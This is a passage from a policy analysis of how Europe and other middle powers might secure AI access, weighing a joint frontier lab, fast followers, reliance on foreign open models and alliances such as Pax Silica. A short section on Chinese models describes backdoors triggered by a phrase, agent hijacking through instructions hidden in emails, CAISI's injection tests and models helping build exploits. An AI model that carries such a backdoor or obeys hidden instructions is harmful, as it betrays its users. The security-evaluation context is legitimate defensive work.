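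The allowance for electricity looks too low. Machines drawing 5.5 GW all year use about 48 million megawatt-hours. At €120 per megawatt-hour, twice the American price assumed earlier for the gigafactories, that costs nearly €6 billion a year. The budget for senior researchers may be too high, since the pay rates given for the 150 of them come to less than half of the $10 billion set aside. Neither error would change the total much.

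The $80 billion for political costs is the least well-supported figure. Leicht calls it "a package of bribes". It would pay for cheaper electricity for industry, compensation for regions that host data centres, and dividends for people the project harms. A government that already planned to subsidise industrial electricity might not count that part as a project cost.

Anton Leicht said in an interview with Tom Reed, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), that the price of such a project would rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. At that rate, a project launched in December 2026 would cost about $600 billion.

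A large coalition could afford the original $500 billion. Spread over four years, that is $125 billion a year, or about 0.6% of the EU's annual output if the EU paid alone. The five American companies with the largest capital budgets spend $500 billion in about eight months. But he told Reed that probably no treasury would happily buy its share, because the model has no business case and the United States could obstruct the effort. Governments would have to treat the model like a warplane, which they buy for the capability and not for a financial return.

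Europe's current plans are much smaller. The Associated Press reports that each of the seven gigafactories should have at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips, which would make 700,000 in total, or just under a quarter of what Leicht assumes. The gap is wider still because the tender's minimums for the completed sites total only 600,000 H100-equivalents. That equals about 260,000 Blackwell chips, or 9% of his figure. The sites would also have many other users.

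### Cheaper joint projects

Some researchers think a coalition could reach the frontier for far less. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, propose a partnership of "bridge powers", which have talent and computing capacity but not enough to keep up alone. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so countries gain by sharing that cost. Each country can then run the model on its own machines and under its own law.

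Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the most expensive cluster $20.6 billion. They note that these figures are for one run and one cluster, not annual budgets. In 2024, OpenAI used at least five times as much computing for research as for final training runs. At that ratio, a developer with a $6.6 billion run would need more than $30 billion of computing for research and training, and more again for the next model.

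Their proposal also assumed that five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each would be ready by 2027, but the sites will open later and be smaller. It cites DeepSeek and Mistral as evidence that good design can make up for a smaller budget. Leicht responds that the widely cited low costs of Chinese models cover only the final training run and leave out experiments, post-training and coding agents.

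The two proposals also differ on what a partnership would leave its members with if it failed to reach the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues think they would still have good researchers, datasets and infrastructure. Leicht thinks they would have a mediocre company dependent on subsidies. Both could be right, since the infrastructure would be useful whoever ran it, but $500 billion would be far too much to pay for it.

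CFG's *Building CERN for AI* estimates that a European lab modelled on the particle-physics centre near Geneva would need €30–35 billion in its first three years. The EU has started two much smaller projects.

The European Commission held a competition to train an open model with at least 400 billion parameters, offering the winner up to 2.5% of the capacity of the EuroHPC supercomputers for a year (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). In June it chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, whose model will cover all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The Commission expects the model to perform "at the forefront of global AI capabilities", but this is very unlikely because the prize includes too little compute. Even if the whole network had the power of 100,000 H100s, a generous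 estimate given that its largest machine has 24,000, the winner would get the equivalent of at most 2,500. That is enough for about 3×10^25 FLOP in a year, and the largest training runs now probably use more than sixty times as much.

The other project grew out of the Frontier AI Initiative, which the Commission announced in October 2025 and launched a month later in Berlin (European Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI* (2026)). On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the Commission. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes EFAI as a research laboratory that combines public computing capacity with private investment. It will be a non-profit, and private partners have promised €800 million over five years (Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026)).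 Its initial funding exceeds €1 billion, and it should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

EFAI will have about 100 million hours of chip time a year, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an automated summary of a French news report. That equals about 11,400 chips running all year. If they were H100s, a single training run using all of them for a year would reach about 1.4×10^26 FLOP, perhaps 7% of a current frontier run.

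EFAI therefore cannot compete by the usual methods, and its founders do not plan to. It will study new kinds of AI, such as *world models*, which learn how the physical world behaves. Early plans also included AI agents and reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward (MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*). CFG's *Frontier AI Initiative* argues that a non-profit can take research risks that commercial labs avoid. Leicht thinks such bets are worth making as part of a larger portfolio. But if a better method exists, he thinks an American lab with far more chips will probably find it first, and a lab in Europe that did find it would still need that many chips to exploit it.

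### Mistral and South Korea as fast followers

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is Europe's best-known fast follower. By September 2025 it had raised nearly €3 billion, including €1.3 billion from ASML. Its Large 4 model trails the best closed models by more than four months.

Selling a model is hard when Chinese developers give better ones away, so Mistral now sells other things too. According to Brookings, it has expanded into running models on European machines, hosting other developers' models and building computing capacity. The Associated Press reports that it operates one of the EU's largest AI data centres. In December Mistral agreed to develop more capacity with ASML, work with Airbus on low-emission aircraft, and build models with BMW and Siemens for vehicle design and testing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. Such customers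 are buying privacy, European hosting and a model fitted to their own data, so they may accept one that is some months old.

Brookings reads Mistral's move into hosting as a sign of weakness. In its view, Mistral relies on Nvidia for chips and on Microsoft for financing and customers, and the move shows how hard it is for a European company to support itself on models alone. That may be so, but for continuity of supply, a company that can both build a model and run it in Europe is more useful than one that only builds it.

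South Korea is using a competition to develop fast followers. In August 2025 the government chose five teams for its Sovereign AI Foundation Model project, which has a budget of about 530 billion won (roughly $390 million). It asked them to reach 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, and it eliminates teams at regular reviews. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly because Naver's model reused a component trained by China's Alibaba.

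Brookings, citing the South Korean science ministry, reports that Epoch AI added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable models. The ministry counts eight notable models for South Korea in 2025, compared with 59 for the United States and 35 for China. This is a good return on less than a thousandth of Leicht's budget, although the companies also spend their own money and the list does not measure how close a model is to the frontier. Mistral's Large 4 outscored every other model from outside the United States and China when it came out, so the Korean models were further from the frontier than Mistral.

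### The fast-follower dilemma

Leicht argues that a fast follower is either unnecessary or too weak. If the United States keeps selling its best models, a country should buy them and spend its money on using them well. If the United States withholds them and they are decisive, a model that is months behind will not protect anyone.

A closed frontier would also be harder to follow. Followers learn a lot by studying the leaders' models and training on their output, a technique called *distillation*, which they can't do without access to those models. The leaders would also have better coding agents for building the next model. He told Reed that he expects the lag of about four months to grow. There is little sign of that yet. Abecassis and colleagues put the lag of some open models at three months in late 2025, and Epoch AI estimates about four months for 2026, a difference too small to mean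 much. But these estimates compare released models, so they would not show a growing gap between what American labs sell and what they keep.

The dilemma is most convincing if access is either fully open or permanently closed, and in June it was neither. A European fast-follower model could have handled most office work during those 18 days, but so could an already downloaded Chinese or American open-weight model.

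Washington could also hold back the newest models and keep selling older ones. A follower would then help only if it was better than the models still on sale. Large 4, with a lag of more than four months, might not be better than those models.

Leicht accepts that a follower is useful for confidential work, such as training a model further on a company's private data. Foreign open-weight models offer much the same privacy if they run on the customer's own machines. A domestic developer adds accountability, because a defence ministry can ask it what went into the model. The ministry can also worry less about flaws that a foreign government might have planted. Foreign models can also have restrictive licences, and Abecassis and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama licence prohibits most military uses.

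A follower model has some bargaining value because a buyer with a usable alternative can refuse bad terms. Leicht thinks open-weight followers, such as the Chinese models, already reduce American developers' leverage a little. Brookings notes that near-frontier Chinese models are almost free, which weakens the commercial case for spending heavily on another general model. A European follower would mainly improve the bargaining position of hospitals, ministries and other buyers that will not use Chinese models.

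Many tasks, including translation, summaries and routine questions about taxes or benefits, do not need the best model. A fast follower's model can do these well, though it would be a poor choice for cyberdefence.

In most of these cases, the main alternative to building a follower is using a foreign open-weight model, which the bloc would not have to pay to develop. Whether a follower is worth paying for therefore depends on how long foreign developers keep publishing their weights, and on which of them European governments trust. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press for an end to such releases as open models become more dangerous. Existing copies would still work but would become outdated, and a bloc with its own developer could replace them.

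That risk seems worth insuring against at a cost like South Korea's. Leicht mostly agrees. He wants governments to encourage followers through ordinary economic policy, but not to create one through a big joint project. His dilemma refutes the claim, often made by politicians, that a follower can replace access to the frontier, but it doesn't refute the case for a cheap fallback.

### Why Airbus delivered and Gaia-X did not

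A larger project would need several governments to work together, which Europe has done with mixed results. Brookings compares Airbus, which became one of the world's two large aircraft makers, with Gaia-X, a 2019 Franco-German plan for a European network of cloud services.

Airbus had an organisation responsible for delivering a particular aircraft, money to build it and binding orders from airlines. Governments lent much of the development money, and state-owned Air France was the first customer. Gaia-X had an association that wrote standards, but it had little capital and no single member was responsible for a product. It also admitted the American cloud companies whose dominance it was supposed to reduce, and the French provider Scaleway left in 2021. After years of pilot projects, Gaia-X had produced no competitor to the American companies.

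EFAI improves on Gaia-X because one laboratory will be responsible for the work. But as a research body, it has no product and no customers. EUROPA does have a product, but the Commission announced no purchases along with the prize. Brookings would start with a few governments and companies that commit to buying the results, and suggests building on Noetra, a Japanese project to develop models for robots and industry.

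Leicht's project comes closest to Airbus. It would have a single company, public owners who cannot sell early, and governments as its first customers. He would also consider protecting it from American competitors in its home market. But France and Germany launched Airbus in 1969–70, and it did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. Airbus could succeed at that pace because an airliner sells for decades. Leicht estimates that a frontier model keeps its value for about three months, so an AI project with Airbus's institutions could still fail if it moved as slowly.

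### Whether a third contender would make the race more dangerous

European leaders have been asking the leading developers to slow down. Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reported the Commission president's appeal on 16 September. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six days later, leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. Making these demands while funding a new competitor would be awkward. Opponents of a frontier project also fear that it would give the United States and China another reason to hurry. The project would add another party to any agreement on limits and another set of model weights that could be stolen.

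Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership could start a "race-to-the-top". Good researchers are scarce, and many dislike the secrecy of the large labs. If a responsible public project attracted them, other developers would have to improve their practices to compete. Members would also have more influence in negotiations over global rules. CFG adds that a non-profit would not face the pressure to "release or perish".

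This reply works much better for a research laboratory such as EFAI than for Leicht's project. As he points out, his company would face less commercial pressure than OpenAI or Anthropic, but it would copy their structure and have to reach the frontier before voters lost patience. Governments that had spent $500 billion would find it very hard to hold back a finished model over a safety concern. American companies already race one another, however, so a newcomer would probably add little pressure until it was close to catching up, which means the danger grows with the project's chances of success.

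A fast follower puts less pressure on the leaders because it does not threaten their position. But if it publishes its weights, as Mistral does and EUROPA plans to, it cannot withdraw a model that is good enough to help with a serious cyberattack.

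## Relying on other countries' models and specialising in applying them

A bloc can also let others build the models and concentrate on using them. Europeans already use AI about as much as Americans do, although they have paid for very little of its development. Politicians rarely defend this free-riding in public, but it can be a rational policy as long as foreign developers keep supplying good models and the bloc has a fallback in case they stop.

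### Why free-riding can pay

A European frontier project would have to repeat most of the American developers' spending just to offer customers something they can already buy. Leicht points out that even American companies close to the frontier seem to see no business case for coming second, since xAI now rents its computing power to Anthropic, a competitor.

A European company that subscribes to an American model helps pay for its development, so it is only partly free-riding. But it takes almost none of the risk, because it can cancel when a better model comes out, and American investors bear the loss if a model fails. People who download open weights pay the developer nothing.

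Competition also keeps prices down. According to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index in early December, eight points below the leader, at an average cost of $1.01 a task. Older capabilities get even cheaper. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance frontier models had reached a year or less before.

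Inventors usually keep little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured about 2% of the benefits of their innovations since 1948, and that most of the rest went to consumers. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson found something similar for generative AI in 2025. They asked Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up these tools for a month, and the average answer was $98. Across 82 million users, that comes to about $97 billion for 2024, while the main developers earned roughly $7 billion from American users.

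People answer such questions imprecisely, and developers now earn far more. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue alone at more than $65 billion a year. Developers therefore probably get a larger share of the gains than before, though users may still get most of them.

A bloc that only buys models gives up much of the economic return and depends on several developers continuing to compete. Cloutier and colleagues describe investors' fear that cheap open models will make all models interchangeable, which would be disastrous for the leading developers' margins. European buyers would gain at first but lose later if some developers left the market and the rest raised prices.

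### How far behind the fallback is

If American models became unavailable, most European users would turn to open-weight ones. How far these lag behind the frontier depends on the test. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers skill at attacking computer systems. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, covers general ability too.

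| What the test measured | Tester and date | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Best available | 4 months on average |
| General ability | CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| General ability | CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Cyberattack skills | AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
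| Cyberattack skills | Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photos | Epoch AI, September 2026 | Several | About 7 months |

The most quoted estimate of open models' lag, four months, is probably too low for difficult work, because open models tend to do better on public tests than on private ones. CAISI measured the open model GLM-5.2 at 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 81% on a public set of software problems. On PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites a program in another language, they scored 42% and 78%. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

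Being a month behind may also matter more than it used to. Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put July's leading open model about six months behind and added that "the months are denser now", because models improve more each month. Huxiu reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Artificial Analysis's index has grown from 4 points in January to 18. The January figure isn't directly comparable because it comes from an older version of the index, but the gap has grown by 6 points since the new version came out in late October. American companies released several models in that period, and the gap may shrink again when Chinese developers respond.

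The cost advantage of open models is also less certain than it was. AISI found that, at the developers' advertised prices, one run of a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Huxiu reports that by December the newer GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 a task on Artificial Analysis's tests, five times as much as GPT-6.2 Sol, and scored 15 points lower. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it needs many more tokens to finish a task.

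During a cut-off, having chips available would matter more than their price. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Just holding these in memory, at one byte each, takes about 35 H100 chips. A large hospital could rent that many from a European data centre, but only if other users had not already taken them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, so a bloc should not count on finding spare chips in an emergency.

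### Whether Europe can rely on Chinese models

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and many developers already choose to use them. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens sent through OpenRouter, a service for switching between models, in one week of November. OpenRouter attracts people who compare prices, so its traffic is weak evidence of what banks or ministries would choose, as they have more reasons to hesitate.

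Some of the risk depends on where the model runs. A company that uses Z.ai's service sends its data to China, but it can avoid this by running the weights on its own machines. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 this way, on servers it controlled.

The weights could also contain a *backdoor*, meaning that the developer has trained the model to misbehave when it meets a particular phrase, and nobody has a reliable way of finding one. A more ordinary danger is *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model will read. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on GLM-5.2 and none succeeded. When CAISI used software to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than other open-weight models but not for as long as closed American ones. Chinese regulations also require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", which should matter more to a broadcaster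 or a school than to a factory.

Chinese open models also have weaker protection against misuse. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it to develop working exploits. European governments cannot avoid this danger by refusing to use the model, because attackers can still download it. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

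Refusing Chinese models would also leave the bloc with a much weaker fallback. The highest-ranked Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scores 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 25 for Mistral's Large 4. A sensible compromise would be to choose models according to their use. A tax office could keep a tested Chinese model on isolated machines for emergencies, while a defence ministry could accept a weaker European one.

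Relying on Chinese weights is still a weaker form of dependence than relying on an American service. The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing new models, but it could not take back those already published.

### What a cut-off would cost

A simple formula helps to judge how much this dependence is worth paying to avoid. The expected yearly loss from a cut-off is

q × d × (value of frontier access − value of the fallback)

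where q is the chance of a cut-off in a given year and d is its length in years. The two values are what users would gain in a full year, after paying for the service.

Suppose, for illustration, that frontier access is worth $200 billion a year to the bloc, about 1% of the EU's annual output, and that the chance of a cut-off is 10%. The June 2026 cut-off lasted 18 days, or 0.049 years. If another lasted as long and the fallback were worth 80% as much as the frontier, the bloc would lose value at a rate of $40 billion a year, and the expected loss would be 0.1 × 0.049 × $40 billion, or about $0.2 billion. If the cut-off lasted a year and the fallback were worth only 40% as much, the expected loss would be 0.1 × 1 × $120 billion, or $12 billion.

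| Length of cut-off | Fallback worth 80% | Fallback worth 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days | $0.2 billion | $0.6 billion |
| One year | $4 billion | $12 billion |

The lower value for the fallback is more plausible in a long cut-off, because frontier models would keep improving while European users worked with older ones.

Leicht's frontier project would cost about $125 billion a year for four years, ten times the largest figure in the table. Even if a year-long cut-off were certain every year, the annual loss would be $120 billion, slightly less than the project would cost. If the chance of a cut-off were 10% a year, frontier access would have to be worth about $2.1 trillion a year, or a tenth of the EU's output, for the avoided loss alone to justify the project.

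That is far above any current estimate, but it would not be absurd if AI agents came to do a large share of office work. Leicht's case for the project depends on frontier AI becoming this important and on Washington staying this unpredictable. The comparison also leaves out the value of the company that governments would own and how long they would wait for its first frontier model.

The formula is more useful for judging cheaper measures. Raising the value of the fallback from 40% to 80% saves an expected $8 billion a year if the danger is a year-long cut-off, and about $0.4 billion if it is an 18-day one. A bloc could get much of that improvement by storing good open weights, reserving chips to run them and making essential services practise switching to them.

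Most of the formula's omissions lead it to understate the losses from dependence. It assumes that users can switch at once, but in practice the first days would be the worst. It also counts lost usefulness but not harm from adversaries. If attackers had a better model than a power company's defenders, one successful attack could do more damage than weeks of lost office work. Barczentewicz adds military, intelligence and financial uses to the areas where a few months' lead can be decisive.

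The formula also omits coercion short of a cut-off. It would show no loss if the EU weakened a law because Washington threatened to restrict access. A government that wanted to apply pressure would choose a war or a financial crisis, when access was worth most. If cut-offs came only when access was worth five times as much as usual, the expected loss would be five times as large. The largest figure in the table would then be $60 billion, still about half the yearly cost of Leicht's project.

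### What could end free-riding

Relying on other countries' models stops working if developers no longer sell their best ones. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones. Axios also reported that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

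If the companies did keep their best models to themselves, European firms would have to compete against tools they could not buy. A developer could use its private model to design drugs or write software, sell the results, and capture much more of the gain. Both companies still earn large revenues by selling access, which gives them a strong reason to continue. But they could quickly stop for safety reasons, and European governments would have no say in the decision.

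The fallback could also get worse. Chinese developers appear to have learned partly from American models through distillation. Zvi calls Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled", and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that distillation may explain its weak results at developing cyberattacks. DW describes American accusations of intellectual property theft. Europe's fallback if it loses American models therefore depends partly on whether Chinese developers can still learn from them. Huxiu already lists restrictions on distillation, along with chip controls, among the reasons for the wider gap.

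Chinese companies may also publish less. Epoch AI's data list Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the company's own service. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot released K3 under a custom licence, which can limit commercial use. These companies have a financial reason to restrict access further. According to CAISI, Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025 and had a market value of $65 billion in July 2026. Its investors must expect revenue to rise enormously, which will be hard if customers can run its best models without paying it.

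Finally, AI may speed up research at the companies that already lead. Huxiu reports that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development, up from less than 1%, and that each OpenAI researcher runs agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days every day. It also reports that OpenAI has more than 36 times as much computing power as DeepSeek. Hours of agent work are a poor measure of progress, since much of that work may be of little use. But if AI does speed up research, it helps the companies with the best private models and the most chips more than others. A follower could then stay six months behind while the gap in ability grows.

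A bloc would probably have time to react to stricter licences or a slowly growing lag. It would have much less time if the leaders stopped releasing new models, and stockpiled open weights would not replace the models they withheld.

### Adoption and who gains from it

A bloc that buys its models instead of developing them can put the savings into using them well. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gained more from spreading technologies such as electricity through the whole economy than from inventing them first. The comparison is encouraging for Europe, but a foreign government could cut off its access to AI models, which was not a risk with a factory's electric motors.

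AI adoption varies widely across Europe. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The share was 42% in Denmark and about 5% in Romania. These surveys count a company that uses AI to translate emails the same as one that has reorganised its factory around AI, so they overstate how much of the economic gain Europe is getting.

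Deeper use takes skilled work. Barczentewicz, who builds AI tools for legal research, runs small open models for repetitive tasks and has a frontier model write the code and check the results. He warns that adapting a small model is often slow and needs expensive expertise, which can cancel the savings from using one. A company that specialises in making AI work in hospitals, for example, can sell that expertise regardless of who built the underlying model, and it keeps more of the gain if it can switch models when a supplier raises prices.

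### Industrial AI and the Chinese objection

Brookings argues that middle powers should specialise in industrial and *physical AI*, which controls robots, vehicles and other machines. American suppliers are less established there than in chatbots and office software. Europe, Japan and South Korea also have decades of factory data that is not available on the internet.

The main example is Japan's Noetra, which is building models that combine text, images and other data for use in factories, transport, health care and energy systems. The government's technology agency selected it, and 44 companies and organisations have invested. Sony, Honda, SoftBank and NEC are taking part in the research.

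Competing manufacturers do not want to show one another their data, but Brookings argues that they can use *federated training*. Each company trains a copy of the model on its own premises and sends only the changes in the model's parameters to a coordinator, which combines them and returns an improved model to everyone. The raw data never leaves the plant, although the parameter changes can reveal something about it unless the companies add further protection.

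Noetra would still depend on the United States, because its planned cluster will use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Germany seems to be accepting the same trade-off. Domain-b's *Germany prepares Nvidia pact to advance industrial AI and robotics* (2026) reports that Berlin is preparing a cooperation agreement with Nvidia. A bloc that specialises in applications gains bargaining power from its data and customers, but not control over its chips.

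China's strength in robotics is the main objection to the whole strategy. According to the International Federation of Robotics, China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and had about 2 million in operation, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan. Each of these robots can produce training data, so China may have more of the data that is supposed to give middle powers their advantage. Chinese manufacturers also supplied more than half of the robots installed in China that year. Specialised companies can also come under foreign ownership. Kuka, Germany's best-known robot maker, has belonged to the Chinese company Midea for about a decade.

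Brookings accepts that middle powers would lose if they competed on scale or price, so it favours critical systems such as power grids and railways, where security services and insurers may reject a Chinese controller however cheap it is. This is a good approach for critical infrastructure, but it gives up much of ordinary manufacturing, where a car-parts factory will usually buy the cheaper robot.

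The full version of this strategy is also expensive. Brookings expects it to need several hundred billion dollars over several years, far more than the tens of billions that existing European and national funds could plausibly provide. That is close to the cost of Leicht's frontier project, but governments can spend it gradually, whereas a half-finished frontier model is worth very little. A better control system for one country's railways, for example, is useful even if nobody pays for the next project.

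The EU received its own plan on 30 November 2026, when Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, presented a blueprint covering health, transport, food and farming, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics (EUbusiness, *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth*, 2026). He proposes ten initiatives, each with a goal for 2030 and steps for the next 12 months. He also wants simpler rules, more data sharing, certification of AI models and targeted financing. He thinks Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026).

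Alongside the six industries, the blueprint's full list includes globally competitive AI models, more computing capacity and next-generation chips, according to The News International's *EU unveils 'industrial AI blueprint' to lead global race* (2026). Snabe wants Europe to have 15% of the world's compute, about three times its present share. A bloc that tries to do all of this is not specialising. The plan is also not binding, and the Commission is taking comments until 22 January 2027.

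Snabe also chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which sells industrial automation and would benefit from this policy. The European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* states that a thorough assessment found no conflict of interest and that he would suspend his roles at Google Cloud and the American software company C3.ai. The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash* objects that the Commission has not published the assessment. His connection to Siemens is a reason to check whether the money would go to new companies as well as established ones, though it does not make the advice wrong, since Brookings independently reached a similar view.

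Public buyers will probably decide whether the strategy works. Brookings wants governments to make binding commitments to buy one another's systems, so that a Japanese controller could win a contract for a German power grid, and vice versa. The orders would bring suppliers revenue, as well as operating data for improving their products. Without such commitments, a hospital or port with a tight budget has little reason to pay more for a system from a friendly country.

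## Alliances with the United States and among middle powers

All AI alliances depend on long-term commitments. A Japanese company that wants to supply German power grids, for example, has to believe that Germany will still be buying in five years. A non-leading bloc can look for partners in the United States, China or other middle powers, but the partner that can offer the most may be the least bound to deliver it.

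### What allies exchange

| What a partner can offer | Who has a lot of it | How easily the partner can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Access to frontier models | United States | Within hours |
| Chips | United States, Taiwan, South Korea | It can stop deliveries but not recall installed chips |
| Money | EU, Japan, Gulf states | Easily before payment, hardly at all afterwards |
| Energy and sites | Canada, Norway, Gulf states | Slowly, and at a high cost to itself |
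| Data | European and East Asian manufacturers | It can stop updates but not erase copies |
| Procurement | Large public buyers, such as EU governments | Usually when a contract ends |
| Diplomatic support | Any government | Overnight |

Middle powers mostly offer things that are hard to take back. A country that builds a power plant for an American data centre cannot easily undo it, but the access it gets in return can end in an afternoon, as it did in June 2026.

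A promise is more credible if the partner delivers first, would lose something by breaking it, or has to answer to a court. Putting the promise in law helps only somewhat. The January 2025 chip rule was a formal regulation, yet the next administration announced its end within four months. An act of Congress would be harder to undo. Commercial contracts offer less protection than they seem to, because an American supplier cannot deliver if it cannot get an export licence.

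### Pax Silica and the EU's signature

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to models. Members sign the *Pax Silica Declaration*, a short text with very few firm commitments and no quantities, deadlines or penalties. They "encourage" joint projects, "seek" to build trusted networks and data centres, and "intend" to strengthen cooperation on economic and national security. They also support coordinating against dumping and overcapacity, and cooperating to enforce their own rules on sensitive technology. They will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology.

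Washington's restriction of Fable 5 in June 2026 tested that last commitment. Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom had all signed before then, but membership did not exempt any of them, even though the United Kingdom asked for an exemption.

The EU took several months to join Pax Silica. On 27 March its member states failed to agree on a negotiating mandate because France would have voted against it, according to Agence Europe's *Semiconductors*. France denied that it was alone, telling the same news agency that seven other countries also wanted clarification and objected to the American refusal to negotiate (Agence Europe's *Pax Silica’ and semi-conductors* (2026)). The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that France described the initiative as an attempt to colonise Europe. France's main concern was who sets the terms for the technology Europe relies on.

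Germany, Italy and the Netherlands firmly supported EU membership of Pax Silica and wanted the bloc to present a united front, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. Their case grew stronger as Greece, Finland and Sweden signed on their own, because the EU could no longer keep its members out and could only decide whether they would take part as a group. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that American strategy treats a fragmented Europe as easier to manage.

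The Commission won over the doubters with a written statement, described in Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. The declaration is "not legally binding", leaves export controls and investment screening unchanged, and does not limit the EU's freedom to regulate. The Commission also promised to report regularly to the member states and seek their guidance. Their ambassadors approved the plan on 3 June without discussion, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026). Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) objects that the European Parliament had not debated the decision and that nobody had published an impact assessment. "Binding" is too strong for a text with no legal force, but political commitments can also be hard to leave, and a debate might have clarified what the EU expected in return.

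The Commission joined on the understanding that an EU–US joint statement of August 2025 guarantees Europe's access to advanced semiconductors, and it undertook to ask Washington to confirm this. In the same statement, the EU said it would buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. Roberto Viola later went to Washington to request the guarantee, but the United States has not given it. The US obligation to sell chips is therefore less clear than the EU's expected purchases.

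The EU also signed the Pax Silica declaration at an awkward time, while Europeans were still cut off from Fable 5. A senior Commission official flew to the United States on 23 June to sign it (Adnkronos, *EU, 'Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today'*, 2026), and the Commission announced the signature two days later (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The EU had decided to join before the cut-off, so it was not giving in to pressure, but it does not seem to have used its signature to regain access either.

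Pax Silica has grown quickly. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. At the June summit, 35 economies signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. Bean notes criticism that the group is unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent about whom it admits, because it excludes Canada and Mexico.

Pax Silica has little funding for the number of countries that have joined. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that money Congress had approved or the department had spent. A second project, a cargo verification system that would start in Panama, could receive up to $50 million, although the public listing gives its total funding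 as zero.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten governments signed a more specific text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

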